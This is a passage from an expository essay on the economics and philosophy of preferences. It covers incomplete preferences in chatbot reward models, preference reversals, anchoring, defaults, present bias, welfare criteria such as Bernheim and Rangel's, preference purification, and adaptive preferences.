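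Forcing people to choose hides the difference. Suppose a chatbot developer shows raters three answers, A, A+ and B, in pairs, with each pair shown equally often. Every rater picks A+ over A, but can't rank either of them against B and so picks at random when B is in the pair. The developer fits the usual reward model to these picks. If B's reward is set to 0, the best fit gives A+ about 0.76 and A about −0.76. The model then predicts that raters will pick A+ over B 68% of the time and B over A 68% of the time, but the true figure is 50% for both.

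The model therefore has a complete ranking, A+ above B above A, although no rater has one. Always giving people A+ does them no harm, since it is a maximal option. But the model also counts the 0.76 gap between A+ and B as a real gain, so a system trained on it will sacrifice something else of value, up to that amount, to supply A+ instead of B.

One remedy is to let raters say that they can't decide. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds this as a third response and proposes mathematical models of what causes it. In its formalism, preferences are complete if a person always gives exactly one of the three responses. Indecision and ties share a symbol, so the formalism alone doesn't distinguish them. But it doesn't require people's responses to be transitive, so it allows the pattern in the careers example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single reward with a vector or an interval,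 and would confine ordinary reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Such a system would sometimes find that no answer was best, and its designers would have to decide how it should choose among the answers that no other answer beats.

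## Choices that change with context, and attempts to extract welfare from them

Even people who can rank two options sometimes reverse the ranking when the wording, the timing or the way of asking changes. The dinner guest who left the last apple also chose differently in different circumstances, but had a good reason. In many experiments, participants change their choices for reasons that few of them would defend. An economist who wants to measure their welfare then has to decide which choice to use as evidence of it.

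### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs. One gamble in each pair offered a very good chance of a small prize, and the other a modest chance of a large one. The students first chose between the gambles in each pair, and later priced each gamble separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. If a price shows what a gamble is worth to someone, then in each of those pairs they chose the gamble that was worth less to them.

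The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found this hard to believe. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that earlier participants had too little at stake and that the experimenters were psychologists, whom participants might suspect of trickery. Then they ran the test with real money. One of their pairs was:

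| Gamble | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $4 with probability 35/36 | $1 with probability 1/36 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | $16 with probability 11/36 | $1.50 with probability 25/36 | $3.85 |

Participants priced a gamble by naming the lowest sum for which they would sell it. The experimenters then drew an offer at random and, if it was at least the asking price, bought the gamble for the amount offered. Participants do best by naming what the gamble is worth to them, because asking for more can only lose them sales they would have wanted.

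Grether and Plott set out to refute preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Their results instead strengthened the evidence for it. Participants who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time when no money was at stake and 70% of the time when it was. Those who chose the long shot priced the safer gamble higher only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively, so carelessness alone can't explain the pattern.

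In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman compared each gamble with fixed sums of cash to find out what caused the reversals. Only about a tenth came from circular preferences. About two thirds came from overpricing the long shot, probably because people who are asked for a dollar price start from the dollar prize and adjust too little for the odds.

The effect is robust, but experience can weaken it. Collins and James (2015) note that it survived all of Grether and Plott's variations, and that James Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether used an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds with feedback people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. This is more reassuring about markets in which people trade often than about pensions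 and surgery, which most people choose only a few times in their lives.

### Anchors, mugs and defaults

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest fifth offered $16. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an average one. They valued the products sensibly relative to each other, but the overall level of their offers depended on an arbitrary number, or anchor.

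Later studies mostly found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried the same manipulation and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to the abstract quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*. *One swallow doesn't make a summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reported a failure to replicate an experiment in which Ariely's team had asked people how much money they would want for listening to an annoying noise. But in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) looked at the same data before publication and called the results entirely consistent with the original.

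*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate average effect, smaller than in the early experiments. Anchors also seem to work only if people pay them some attention. *Seemingly incidental anchoring* (Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş, 2014) reported that numbers people merely happen to see affect what they will pay. David Shanks and colleagues could not reproduce this in 2020, but they found robust anchoring when people explicitly considered the number. So the keyboard result probably exaggerates the usual size of the effect, but the effect looks real.

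Sometimes people don't know whether they like something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if someone paid them $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. About 35% of the first group wanted to come, but only 8% of the second. In other experiments, the question affected whether people treated the experience as a benefit or a chore even when they had already heard a sample.

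Ownership can also affect choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which of the same sums they would sell it. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, a mug or some cash, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made a similar gap disappear by training participants thoroughly in how the pricing worked, which suggests that some of the gap comes from misunderstanding the procedure.

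Defaults are the most important of these effects for policy. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Among these recruits, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to opt in. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a considerable average effect, though it varied a lot and was sometimes absent.

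Some of this is compatible with stable preferences, since filling in a form takes effort and a new employee may take the default as the company's advice, as the diner in the unfamiliar restaurant learned something from the frog's legs. But if we read the employees' enrolment as a considered preference for saving, we should read the earlier recruits' failure to enrol as a considered preference against it, and nothing suggests that the company had started hiring people who cared more about saving.

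### Plans that people reverse

People's choices also depend on when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungry, than if they chose just after lunch.

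Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate rewards, produces a more regular kind of reversal. The usual model multiplies utility by $\delta$ for each period of delay and multiplies everything after the present by a further factor $\beta$, with both numbers below 1. As Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, write it, a person at time $t$ maximises

$$U_t = u(c_t) + \beta \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \delta^{\,k-t} u(c_k),$$

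where $c_k$ is consumption in period $k$. Suppose someone can have a treat worth 10 in week 5 or one worth 12 in week 6, and that $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.99$.

| When the person chooses | Value of 10 in week 5 | Value of 12 in week 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $0.7 \times 0.99^4 \times 10 = 6.7$ | $0.7 \times 0.99^5 \times 12 = 8.0$ | Wait |
| Week 5 | $10$ | $0.7 \times 0.99 \times 12 = 8.3$ | Don't wait |

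In week 1 both treats are in the future, so $\beta$ reduces their values by the same proportion and the person plans to wait. By week 5 $\beta$ reduces only the value of the later treat. If $\beta$ were 1, the person would stick to the plan.

In 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested this with tedious computer tasks. Students divided the work between two dates, once in advance and again on the first date. The second time, they gave themselves about 9% less work for that day than they had planned, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.9. For sums of money the estimate was 0.97, which is close to no bias, perhaps because people needn't spend money on the day they receive it. In 2021 Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer collected 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that people are present-biased on average. They also found large differences between studies and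 modest signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing the bias.

### Tests of consistency

After all this, one might expect people's choices to be chaotic, but in large tests many people come fairly close to maximising a utility function. To measure how close, researchers relax the test for GARP, the condition that a list of purchases must meet to fit some utility function. They count a purchase $x^t$ as revealed preferred to another bundle $y$ only if $y$ was cheaper by a certain margin:

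$$e\,(p^t \cdot x^t) \ge p^t \cdot y.$$

A person's score is the largest $e$, up to 1, at which all violations disappear. The bread and milk shopper twice spent 10 and turned down a bundle that cost 8, so the shopper's score is 0.8.

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman ran this test in 2014 on 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 decisions about dividing money between two accounts at varying exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average score was 0.88, much higher than people would get by choosing at random. Households whose respondent scored one standard deviation higher were 15 to 19% richer, after the researchers allowed for income and education.

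Tests on ordinary purchases give a more mixed picture. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) cites a finding that more than 65% of consumers in a Spanish spending survey violated transitivity, and its own analysis of British data contradicts the model in which every consumer has transitive preferences. But *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) finds support in Canadian and British data for a model in which shoppers weigh the utility of their purchases against the money they spend. A pass-or-fail test also makes people look less consistent than a score does, because a shopper who wastes a few pence fails it just as one who wastes half the budget does.

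Even a perfect score on Choi's test wouldn't rule out an effect of the frame, because participants made all their decisions on the same kind of screen in one sitting. If an anchor raises everything a student is willing to pay, the student can still make perfectly consistent purchases, and so can another student with a lower anchor. Ariely and colleagues warn that such patterns create an "illusion of order". An economist who fitted a utility function to each student's choices would get a good fit for both, but different estimates of what the keyboard was worth.

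### Keeping only the comparisons that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose to respect people's choices where they agree and to leave the rest undecided. The analyst first separates the options from the frame, which may affect what people choose but which the analyst treats as irrelevant to their welfare. Write $C(S,d)$ for the options that a person is willing to choose from the menu $S$ under the frame $d$, and let $G$ be the set of choice situations that the analyst accepts as a guide to welfare. Then $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is also available:

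$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(S,d) \text{ for every } (S,d) \in G \text{ with } x,y \in S.$$

Suppose a cafeteria customer can choose an apple, a slice of cake or a bag of crisps, and the manager sometimes puts the fruit at the front of the counter and sometimes the cake.

| Menu | Choice with fruit at the front | Choice with cake at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, cake | Apple | Cake |
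| Apple, crisps | Apple | Apple |
| Cake, crisps | Cake | Cake |
| Apple, cake, crisps | Apple | Cake |

The customer never chooses crisps when the apple or the cake is available, so both are unambiguously chosen over crisps. The apple and the cake are unranked, because the customer chooses the apple under one frame and the cake under the other. An official could conclude that replacing the crisps with an apple makes the customer better off, but not that replacing the cake with an apple does.

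The relation can't contain cycles, so it can be used to judge improvements. If the apple were unambiguously chosen over the cake, the cake over the crisps and the crisps over the apple, the customer could choose nothing from the full menu, because each item would be ruled out by another. But the customer does choose something. The relation need not be transitive, however. Someone might choose $a$ from $\{a,b\}$, $b$ from $\{b,c\}$, $c$ from $\{a,c\}$ and $a$ from all three. Then $a$ is unambiguously chosen over $b$, and $b$ over $c$, but $a$ and $c$ are unranked because each has been chosen once when the other was available.

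Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion makes more comparisons than theirs without sometimes implying that a person could have done better than something they chose in $G$. Their criterion gives the same answers as the standard model when choices don't conflict, and nearly the same answers when they conflict only slightly. It can also give a range for how much something is worth to a person in money. If someone would choose a mug over any sum below $3.12 but, once they owned it, would part with it only for more than $7.12, the mug's value to them lies between those figures.

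The drawback of respecting every choice is that each new frame can remove comparisons but never add any. Suppose the manager sometimes puts the crisps at the front, and the customer then takes them whenever they are on the menu. The customer has now chosen every option over every other at least once, so no ranking remains.

The same thing can happen with present bias. Bernheim and Rangel treat every possible sequence of decisions leading to an outcome as a frame. They prove that one stream of consumption is unambiguously chosen over another only if it is still better when we discount it by $\beta$ again for every period of delay and discount the other by $\beta$ just once. Take $\beta = 0.95$ per day and $\delta = 1$, and compare two rewards that both arrive in thirty days, with nothing on the other days. The larger one is unambiguously better only if it is worth more than $0.95^{-29}$, or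 about 4.4, times as much as the smaller. If the rewards are a year away, it must be worth more than a hundred million times as much. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods the criterion may be useful for judging short-term procrastination but not retirement saving.

### Discarding mistakes

To get a fuller ranking, the analyst can remove some choices from $G$. Bernheim and Rangel would do this when there is evidence that the person misperceived the options, for example by overlooking one, forgetting a relevant fact or wrongly predicting a consequence. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These pedestrians know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody thinks they want to be run over, so we should rely on the choices they make when they notice the traffic. On this definition, a choice is a mistake if the person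 made it while misperceiving the options and it conflicts with what they choose when they perceive the options correctly.

The evidence can come from outside the choices. A test may show that someone didn't know a crucial fact, or the person may say afterwards that they misread the information. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used neuroscience to argue that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's ability to forecast rewards, so choices made when those cues are present shouldn't count. In the cafeteria, if a pillar hides the apple whenever the cake is at the front, the analyst can discard the choices the customer makes under that frame from menus that include an apple. The apple then ranks above the cake, which still ranks above the crisps.

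Most conflicts are harder to settle. One example is the person who plans in week 1 to wait for the better treat and changes their mind in week 5. Some would trust the plan because the person made it calmly. Others would trust the later choice because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't resolve this. Asking the person in week 1 which choice should count doesn't help either, because their answer would be another choice made in advance.

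To distinguish a frame from a feature of the option, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A red car stays red when an official picks it, so its colour belongs to the option, whereas "chosen by me at the last minute" describes the act of choosing and can't carry over to the official. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that deciding which conditions to ignore takes value judgements from outside the theory of preference. That seems right, although Bernheim and Rangel admit that analysts may disagree about what counts as a frame, and it is useful to make that disagreement explicit.

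The approach also gives the wrong answer for people who knowingly choose what is worse for them. The person who drinks arsenic to save millions might do so however the choice was framed, and the approach would then count drinking it as a benefit to them. Bernheim prefers to define welfare directly by choice because attempts to infer well-being from choices, or to measure it, run into serious conceptual difficulties.

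### Reconstructing the true preference

A bolder approach assumes that people have consistent underlying preferences and that biases distort their choices. Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". The analyst models the bias, estimates its size from a person's choices, and works out what the person would have chosen without it. With present bias, for example, many economists estimate $\beta$ and $\delta$ and then set $\beta$ to 1. In week 5, the treat in week 6 is then worth $0.99 \times 12 = 11.9$, compared with 10 for the earlier treat, so taking the earlier treat counts as a mistake.

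In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a version for doctors. Infante and colleagues describe the case the three had in mind, an unconscious patient who had earlier answered a survey about risky treatments. Suppose the patient had said that 14 years of life for certain was as good as a 90% chance of 20 years and a 10% chance of immediate death. If 20 years has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, and the patient treats probabilities correctly, then 14 years has a utility of 0.9. But people tend to underweight high probabilities, and in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates they treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%. If the patient did the same, 14 years has a utility of only about 0.71.

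Now the doctor must choose between a treatment that gives 14 years for certain and an operation with an 80% chance of 20 years. The doctor avoids the operation without the correction, since 0.9 is more than 0.8, but operates with it, since 0.71 is less than 0.8. The same estimates imply that the patient, if awake, would treat the 80% chance as about 61% and refuse the operation. So following a purified preference can lead the doctor to perform an operation the patient would have refused. Whether this is a correction or an imposition depends on whether the underweighting is a mistake.

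Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging people towards better choices, rely on the same idea. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues argue that this picture assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. But no one has explained how this agent's reasoning produces such preferences, or found evidence that it exists. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, a division also used in models of social media users, but this doesn't show that the inner agent exists. Slow thinking evolved later and seems to support fast thinking, so we have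 no particular reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences on its own.

They illustrate this with an imaginary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations don't settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. His choices then depend on the display just as Joe's do. Even if rationality required a fixed preference, SuperReasoner could pick one arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing from that about what Joe wants.

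The economist Maurice Allais once showed in a similar way that Leonard Savage's preferences violated Savage's own axioms. Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. After redrawing the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, Savage reversed his second preference. Reversing the first instead would also have satisfied the axioms. It is hard to say whether he discovered what he already wanted or formed a new preference.

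Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity is making one, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Cake and fruit have no such ranking, and neither do $3.12 and $7.12 as values of a mug.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. These facts about her actual attitudes are enough to conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues responded in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that this conclusion makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent. Hausman's argument seems stronger in this woman's case, because her concern for her health and her regret both favor fruit. But Joe regrets neither the cake nor the fruit,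 and Hausman's reply offers no way to find his true preference.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, gives the most developed defence of purification. Beck distinguishes a procedural notion of rationality, which concerns how people form their attitudes, from a structural one, which concerns only whether those attitudes fit together. On the structural notion, a purified preference is the one a person would have if their attitudes fitted together, and no special mental process has to produce it. This removes the psychological objection, but a person can usually become consistent in several ways. Joe, for example, could always prefer cake or always prefer fruit. Purification can work if his other attitudes favour one of these, but otherwise an analyst who picks one is choosing for him.

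### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, has proposed giving up preference satisfaction as the standard altogether. In a 2004 article and the book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. Economists should therefore assess the opportunities people have. If $O$ and $O'$ are two sets of options that a person could choose from, then

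$$O \subseteq O' \quad\text{implies that } O' \text{ is at least as good for the person as } O.$$

The cafeteria poses no special problem for Sugden, because he judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Joe has the same opportunities whether the cake is at the front or the back, so nobody has to work out which of his choices reflects his true preferences. A price cut is an improvement because it lets people buy everything they could buy before and more. Sugden also shows that competitive markets do well at providing opportunities even if people's preferences are incoherent, because traders can profit by finding and offering any exchange people would accept. He addresses his recommendations to the people concerned, not to a planner who needs to know what is good for them.

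The rule can compare two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other. It can't rank the sets before and after a shop replaces its apples with cake, or before and after one price rises while another falls. Counting options doesn't help much, since ten nearly identical brands of toothpaste hardly offer more opportunity than a choice between a dentist and a bus ticket. Weighting options by how much people value them would bring back the preferences that Sugden wanted to do without.

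The main difficulty is that people can be worse off with more options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but gives up and buys nothing when there are thirty. Someone trying to quit smoking may be glad that the nearest shop has stopped selling cigarettes. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 59% of the students chose to make their earlier decisions more binding when this was free, but few would pay much for it.

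Sugden answers that being able to bind oneself is also an opportunity, and that a person who changes their mind is still one responsible person, whose later choices are as much their own as their earlier plans. This is a reasonable case for leaving people free to choose, but it doesn't show that they benefit. Suppose a company adds an option that most customers take and later wish they had never been offered. By Sugden's criterion, those customers are no worse off, because they have more opportunities.

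## Preferences that change, and the question of which ones count

When customers choose an option and later wish it had never been offered, an analyst has to decide which of their views to use. Preferences change over a lifetime, but the standard model avoids this question by assuming they are stable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that adolescents care more than other people about novelty and peer approval, and that older people care more about close relationships. Choosing can also change a preference. After picking one of two things, people often come to value it more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with.

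A change in preferences has different implications for welfare depending on its cause. One cause is learning, as when a commuter tries cycling to work, finds that it takes twenty minutes and not the forty she expected, and now prefers the bicycle. She wanted a short journey all along, so her later preference is the better guide. Another cause is habit. Someone who gives up sugar in tea may find two months later that sweet tea tastes horrible, but this person has discovered no new fact about sugar, so neither preference has an obvious claim to be the right one. A third cause is adaptation to limited options, which may lead a girl in a village without a secondary school to stop wanting to study.

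Sometimes the thing being evaluated changes people's preferences. Suppose a video app starts playing the next clip automatically, and after three months people who used to read in the evenings would rather watch videos. The company would judge the feature a success by what users want now, but a failure by what they wanted before.

In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith argued that firms use advertising to create the wants their products satisfy, so satisfying those wants is weak evidence that production does any good. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that few people would want literature or music if they had never encountered them, and that this doesn't make them worthless. Hayek was right that a want can be worth satisfying whatever produced it. But Galbraith needs only the weaker claim that a firm can't cite a want it created as proof that its product was worth having. *A New Theory of Value for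 Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the same worry to AI systems, which can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create.

### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a book first published in 1983, uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. On that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his preferences are weak grounds for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences shaped this way adaptive preferences.

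Suppose lowering the trellis involves a welfare loss of 3 units, and getting the grapes is worth 8 units to the fox when he first sees them, so lowering it is worthwhile. Once he has talked himself out of wanting them, the benefit is 0 and the trellis stays where it is. A cost-benefit analyst who used current preferences would find less reason to end a deprivation the longer it lasted.

The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* mentions two ways the utilitarian standard fails when people adapt their preferences to what they can get. If people adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the standard would not tell us what to do. It also seems wrong to call an adapted preference good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes.

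Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* distinguishes this from wider uses of the idea, which cover people who feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. Sen used the wider idea. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India at that time were typically worse fed and worse cared for. The widows may have come to expect less of their bodies or thought it improper to complain. In either case, a health ministry that relied on the answers would have given priority to the widowers.

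Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seemed to have no sense that anything was wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then demanded clean water and electricity. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She defends a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, even though many people have not wanted women to have them. Iason Gabriel extends the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). A system that acts on people's revealed preferences may be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

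### Whose judgement is adapted?

The obvious danger is that officials will dismiss whatever poor people say they want. In *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, Pennington groups Sen with advocates of nudging, who attribute a taste for fatty food or a low savings rate to cognitive biases. Pennington says both claim to know people's real interests better than their choices show, and both think policy can correct the difference. The charge is partly fair, since somebody has to decide which preferences look suspect. But the remedy Pennington attributes to Sen is public education, which leaves people to make their own choices.

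The philosopher Serene Khader takes the danger more seriously than most people who use the concept. Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. Khader also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused it, because that would portray people as mere victims.

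Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that what someone chooses among bad options is what she would choose if she had better ones. A woman who works twelve hours a day in a brick kiln, when the alternative is hunger, has shown only that she prefers the kiln to hunger. Outsiders also overlook forced trade-offs. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. Finally, outsiders mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

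In the first two cases, the woman's preferences may not have adapted, and the outsider may have read too much into her choice. The distinction matters in practice because better options would help her immediately, whereas the fox would also have to rediscover that he likes grapes. The reviewer raises this objection to Khader, who allows that a rational choice can still come from an adaptive preference. The reviewer asks why the preference should be called adaptive if nothing is wrong with it.

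Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, argues that defining these preferences as failures of autonomy makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say, and recommends assuming that people generally want to flourish. The reviewer objects that this argument draws a conclusion about people's minds from a moral premise. It may be disrespectful to tell someone that a preference isn't really their own, but that doesn't make the preference autonomous. The objection seems right, but Khader's advice to work out the aims of any intervention with the people affected doesn't depend on the argument. The advice is difficult to apply only when those people turn out not to want what Khader counts as flourishing, and Khader admits that these are the hard cases. Terlazzo makes a related complaint that Nussbaum, by judging preferences against an objective standard, can show people only one of two kinds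 of respect they are owed.

Some adaptation is sensible. A dancer whose knees give out at thirty-five may take up teaching and come to prefer it to performing. If she understands how her preference changed and is glad it did, those facts are better evidence of whether she is deprived than her inability to dance. Unlike the fox, who has to believe something false about the grapes, she can prefer teaching while acknowledging what she lost.

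One can sometimes tell adaptation from learning by making the missing option available again. If the fox eats the grapes as soon as somebody lowers the trellis, his contempt for them was probably adaptive. The women's demand for water in Andhra Pradesh is similar evidence, though a sceptic could say that the programme created the desire. The test can't be used for the dancer, because her knees can't be restored.

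### The claim that tastes don't change

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. In their account, someone who listens to more and more Bach is becoming more skilled at listening, while their underlying tastes stay the same. Each hour of listening builds skill that makes later hours more enjoyable, so the same amount of enjoyment takes less time and the person listens more. Stigler and Becker wrote that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes".

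Becker and Kevin Murphy applied the idea to its hardest case in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, utility depends on current consumption $c$ and on a stock $S$ built up by past consumption. A good is addictive if a larger stock makes more consumption worth more, and harmful if a larger stock makes the person worse off:

$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial c\,\partial S} > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial S} < 0.$$

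The addict knows all this and plans accordingly. The toy example below uses invented numbers for how good a year is, depending on whether the person smokes that year and whether they smoked the year before.

| | Doesn't smoke this year | Smokes this year |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't smoke last year | 10 | 11 |
| Smoked last year | 4 | 8 |

Suppose each year counts half as much as the one before it. Someone who has never smoked gets $10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 20$ by not starting and $11 + 4 + 2 + \dots = 19$ by starting and carrying on, so they don't start. Someone who already smokes gets $8 + 4 + 2 + \dots = 16$ by carrying on and $4 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 14$ by quitting, so they carry on. The same table applies to both people, so they have the same tastes in Becker's sense and differ only in whether they have smoked before.

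The example shows that stable tastes don't make purchases a reliable measure of welfare. Smoking this year adds 4 to the smoker's year and only 1 to the non-smoker's, so if money means the same to both, the smoker will pay far more for it. Yet the smoker's prospects are worth 16 and the non-smoker's 20. Consumer surplus would count the gap between smoking and withdrawal as a benefit of cigarettes, even though cigarettes created that gap. Perhaps the smoker started at fifteen without knowing the values in the table, or in a terrible year when smoking was briefly worth much more. We can't tell from this year's purchases whether cigarettes benefited the smoker, because that depends on a comparison of whole lives.

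The model's distinctive prediction is that people smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more tomorrow. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy reported in 1994 that cigarette sales in American states fitted this pattern. But in 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the usual statistical test to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also counted as rational addictions, so passing the test means little. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had better evidence in 2001. They studied tax rises that states had enacted but not yet brought into force, and found that smokers do look ahead. They also showed that smokers with present bias, who plan to quit and keep putting it off, would behave in much the same way. If smokers are fully rational, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm to other people, but if they are present-biased, Gruber and Kőszegi estimated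 that the harm they do to themselves justifies a further tax of at least a dollar a pack.

So the evidence that smokers look ahead doesn't show that smoking is good for them. The broader claim that tastes are stable is difficult to test, because any change in taste can be redescribed as a change in some unobserved stock of skill or habit, much as redescribing the dinner guest's apples can make any choices consistent. The claim is useful in research because it leads economists to look for a changed price before they conclude that people changed. But it assumes too much to answer the welfare question. The sums above put the smoker's years and the non-smoker's on one scale, and it isn't obvious that two people with different values, or one person before and after a deep change, share a scale.

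### Past, present and future selves

Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he does beg her to revoke it. If she wants to do what her husband prefers, she can't decide just by considering his preferences, because his earlier and later ones conflict.

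No simple rule about when people hold a preference can settle whether it counts. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a six-year-old who resolves to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. By fifty he hates roller coasters, and few people think he has any reason to go, so past wishes don't always count. If only present wishes counted, a twenty-year-old who cares nothing about old age would be right not to save for it. Relying on future wishes would justify anything that leaves people pleased afterwards, including successful indoctrination.

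People may also be unable to foresee what they will want. Paul (2019) restates the example that opened the debate, in which you can become a vampire. Your friends who have done it love it, but they tell you that you can't know what it is like until you are one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises L. A. Paul's argument that you can't make such a decision rationally, because you can't know beforehand what the experience will be like and it will also change how you value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued in 2006 that big decisions aren't subject to rationality, because they tend to transform the person who makes them.

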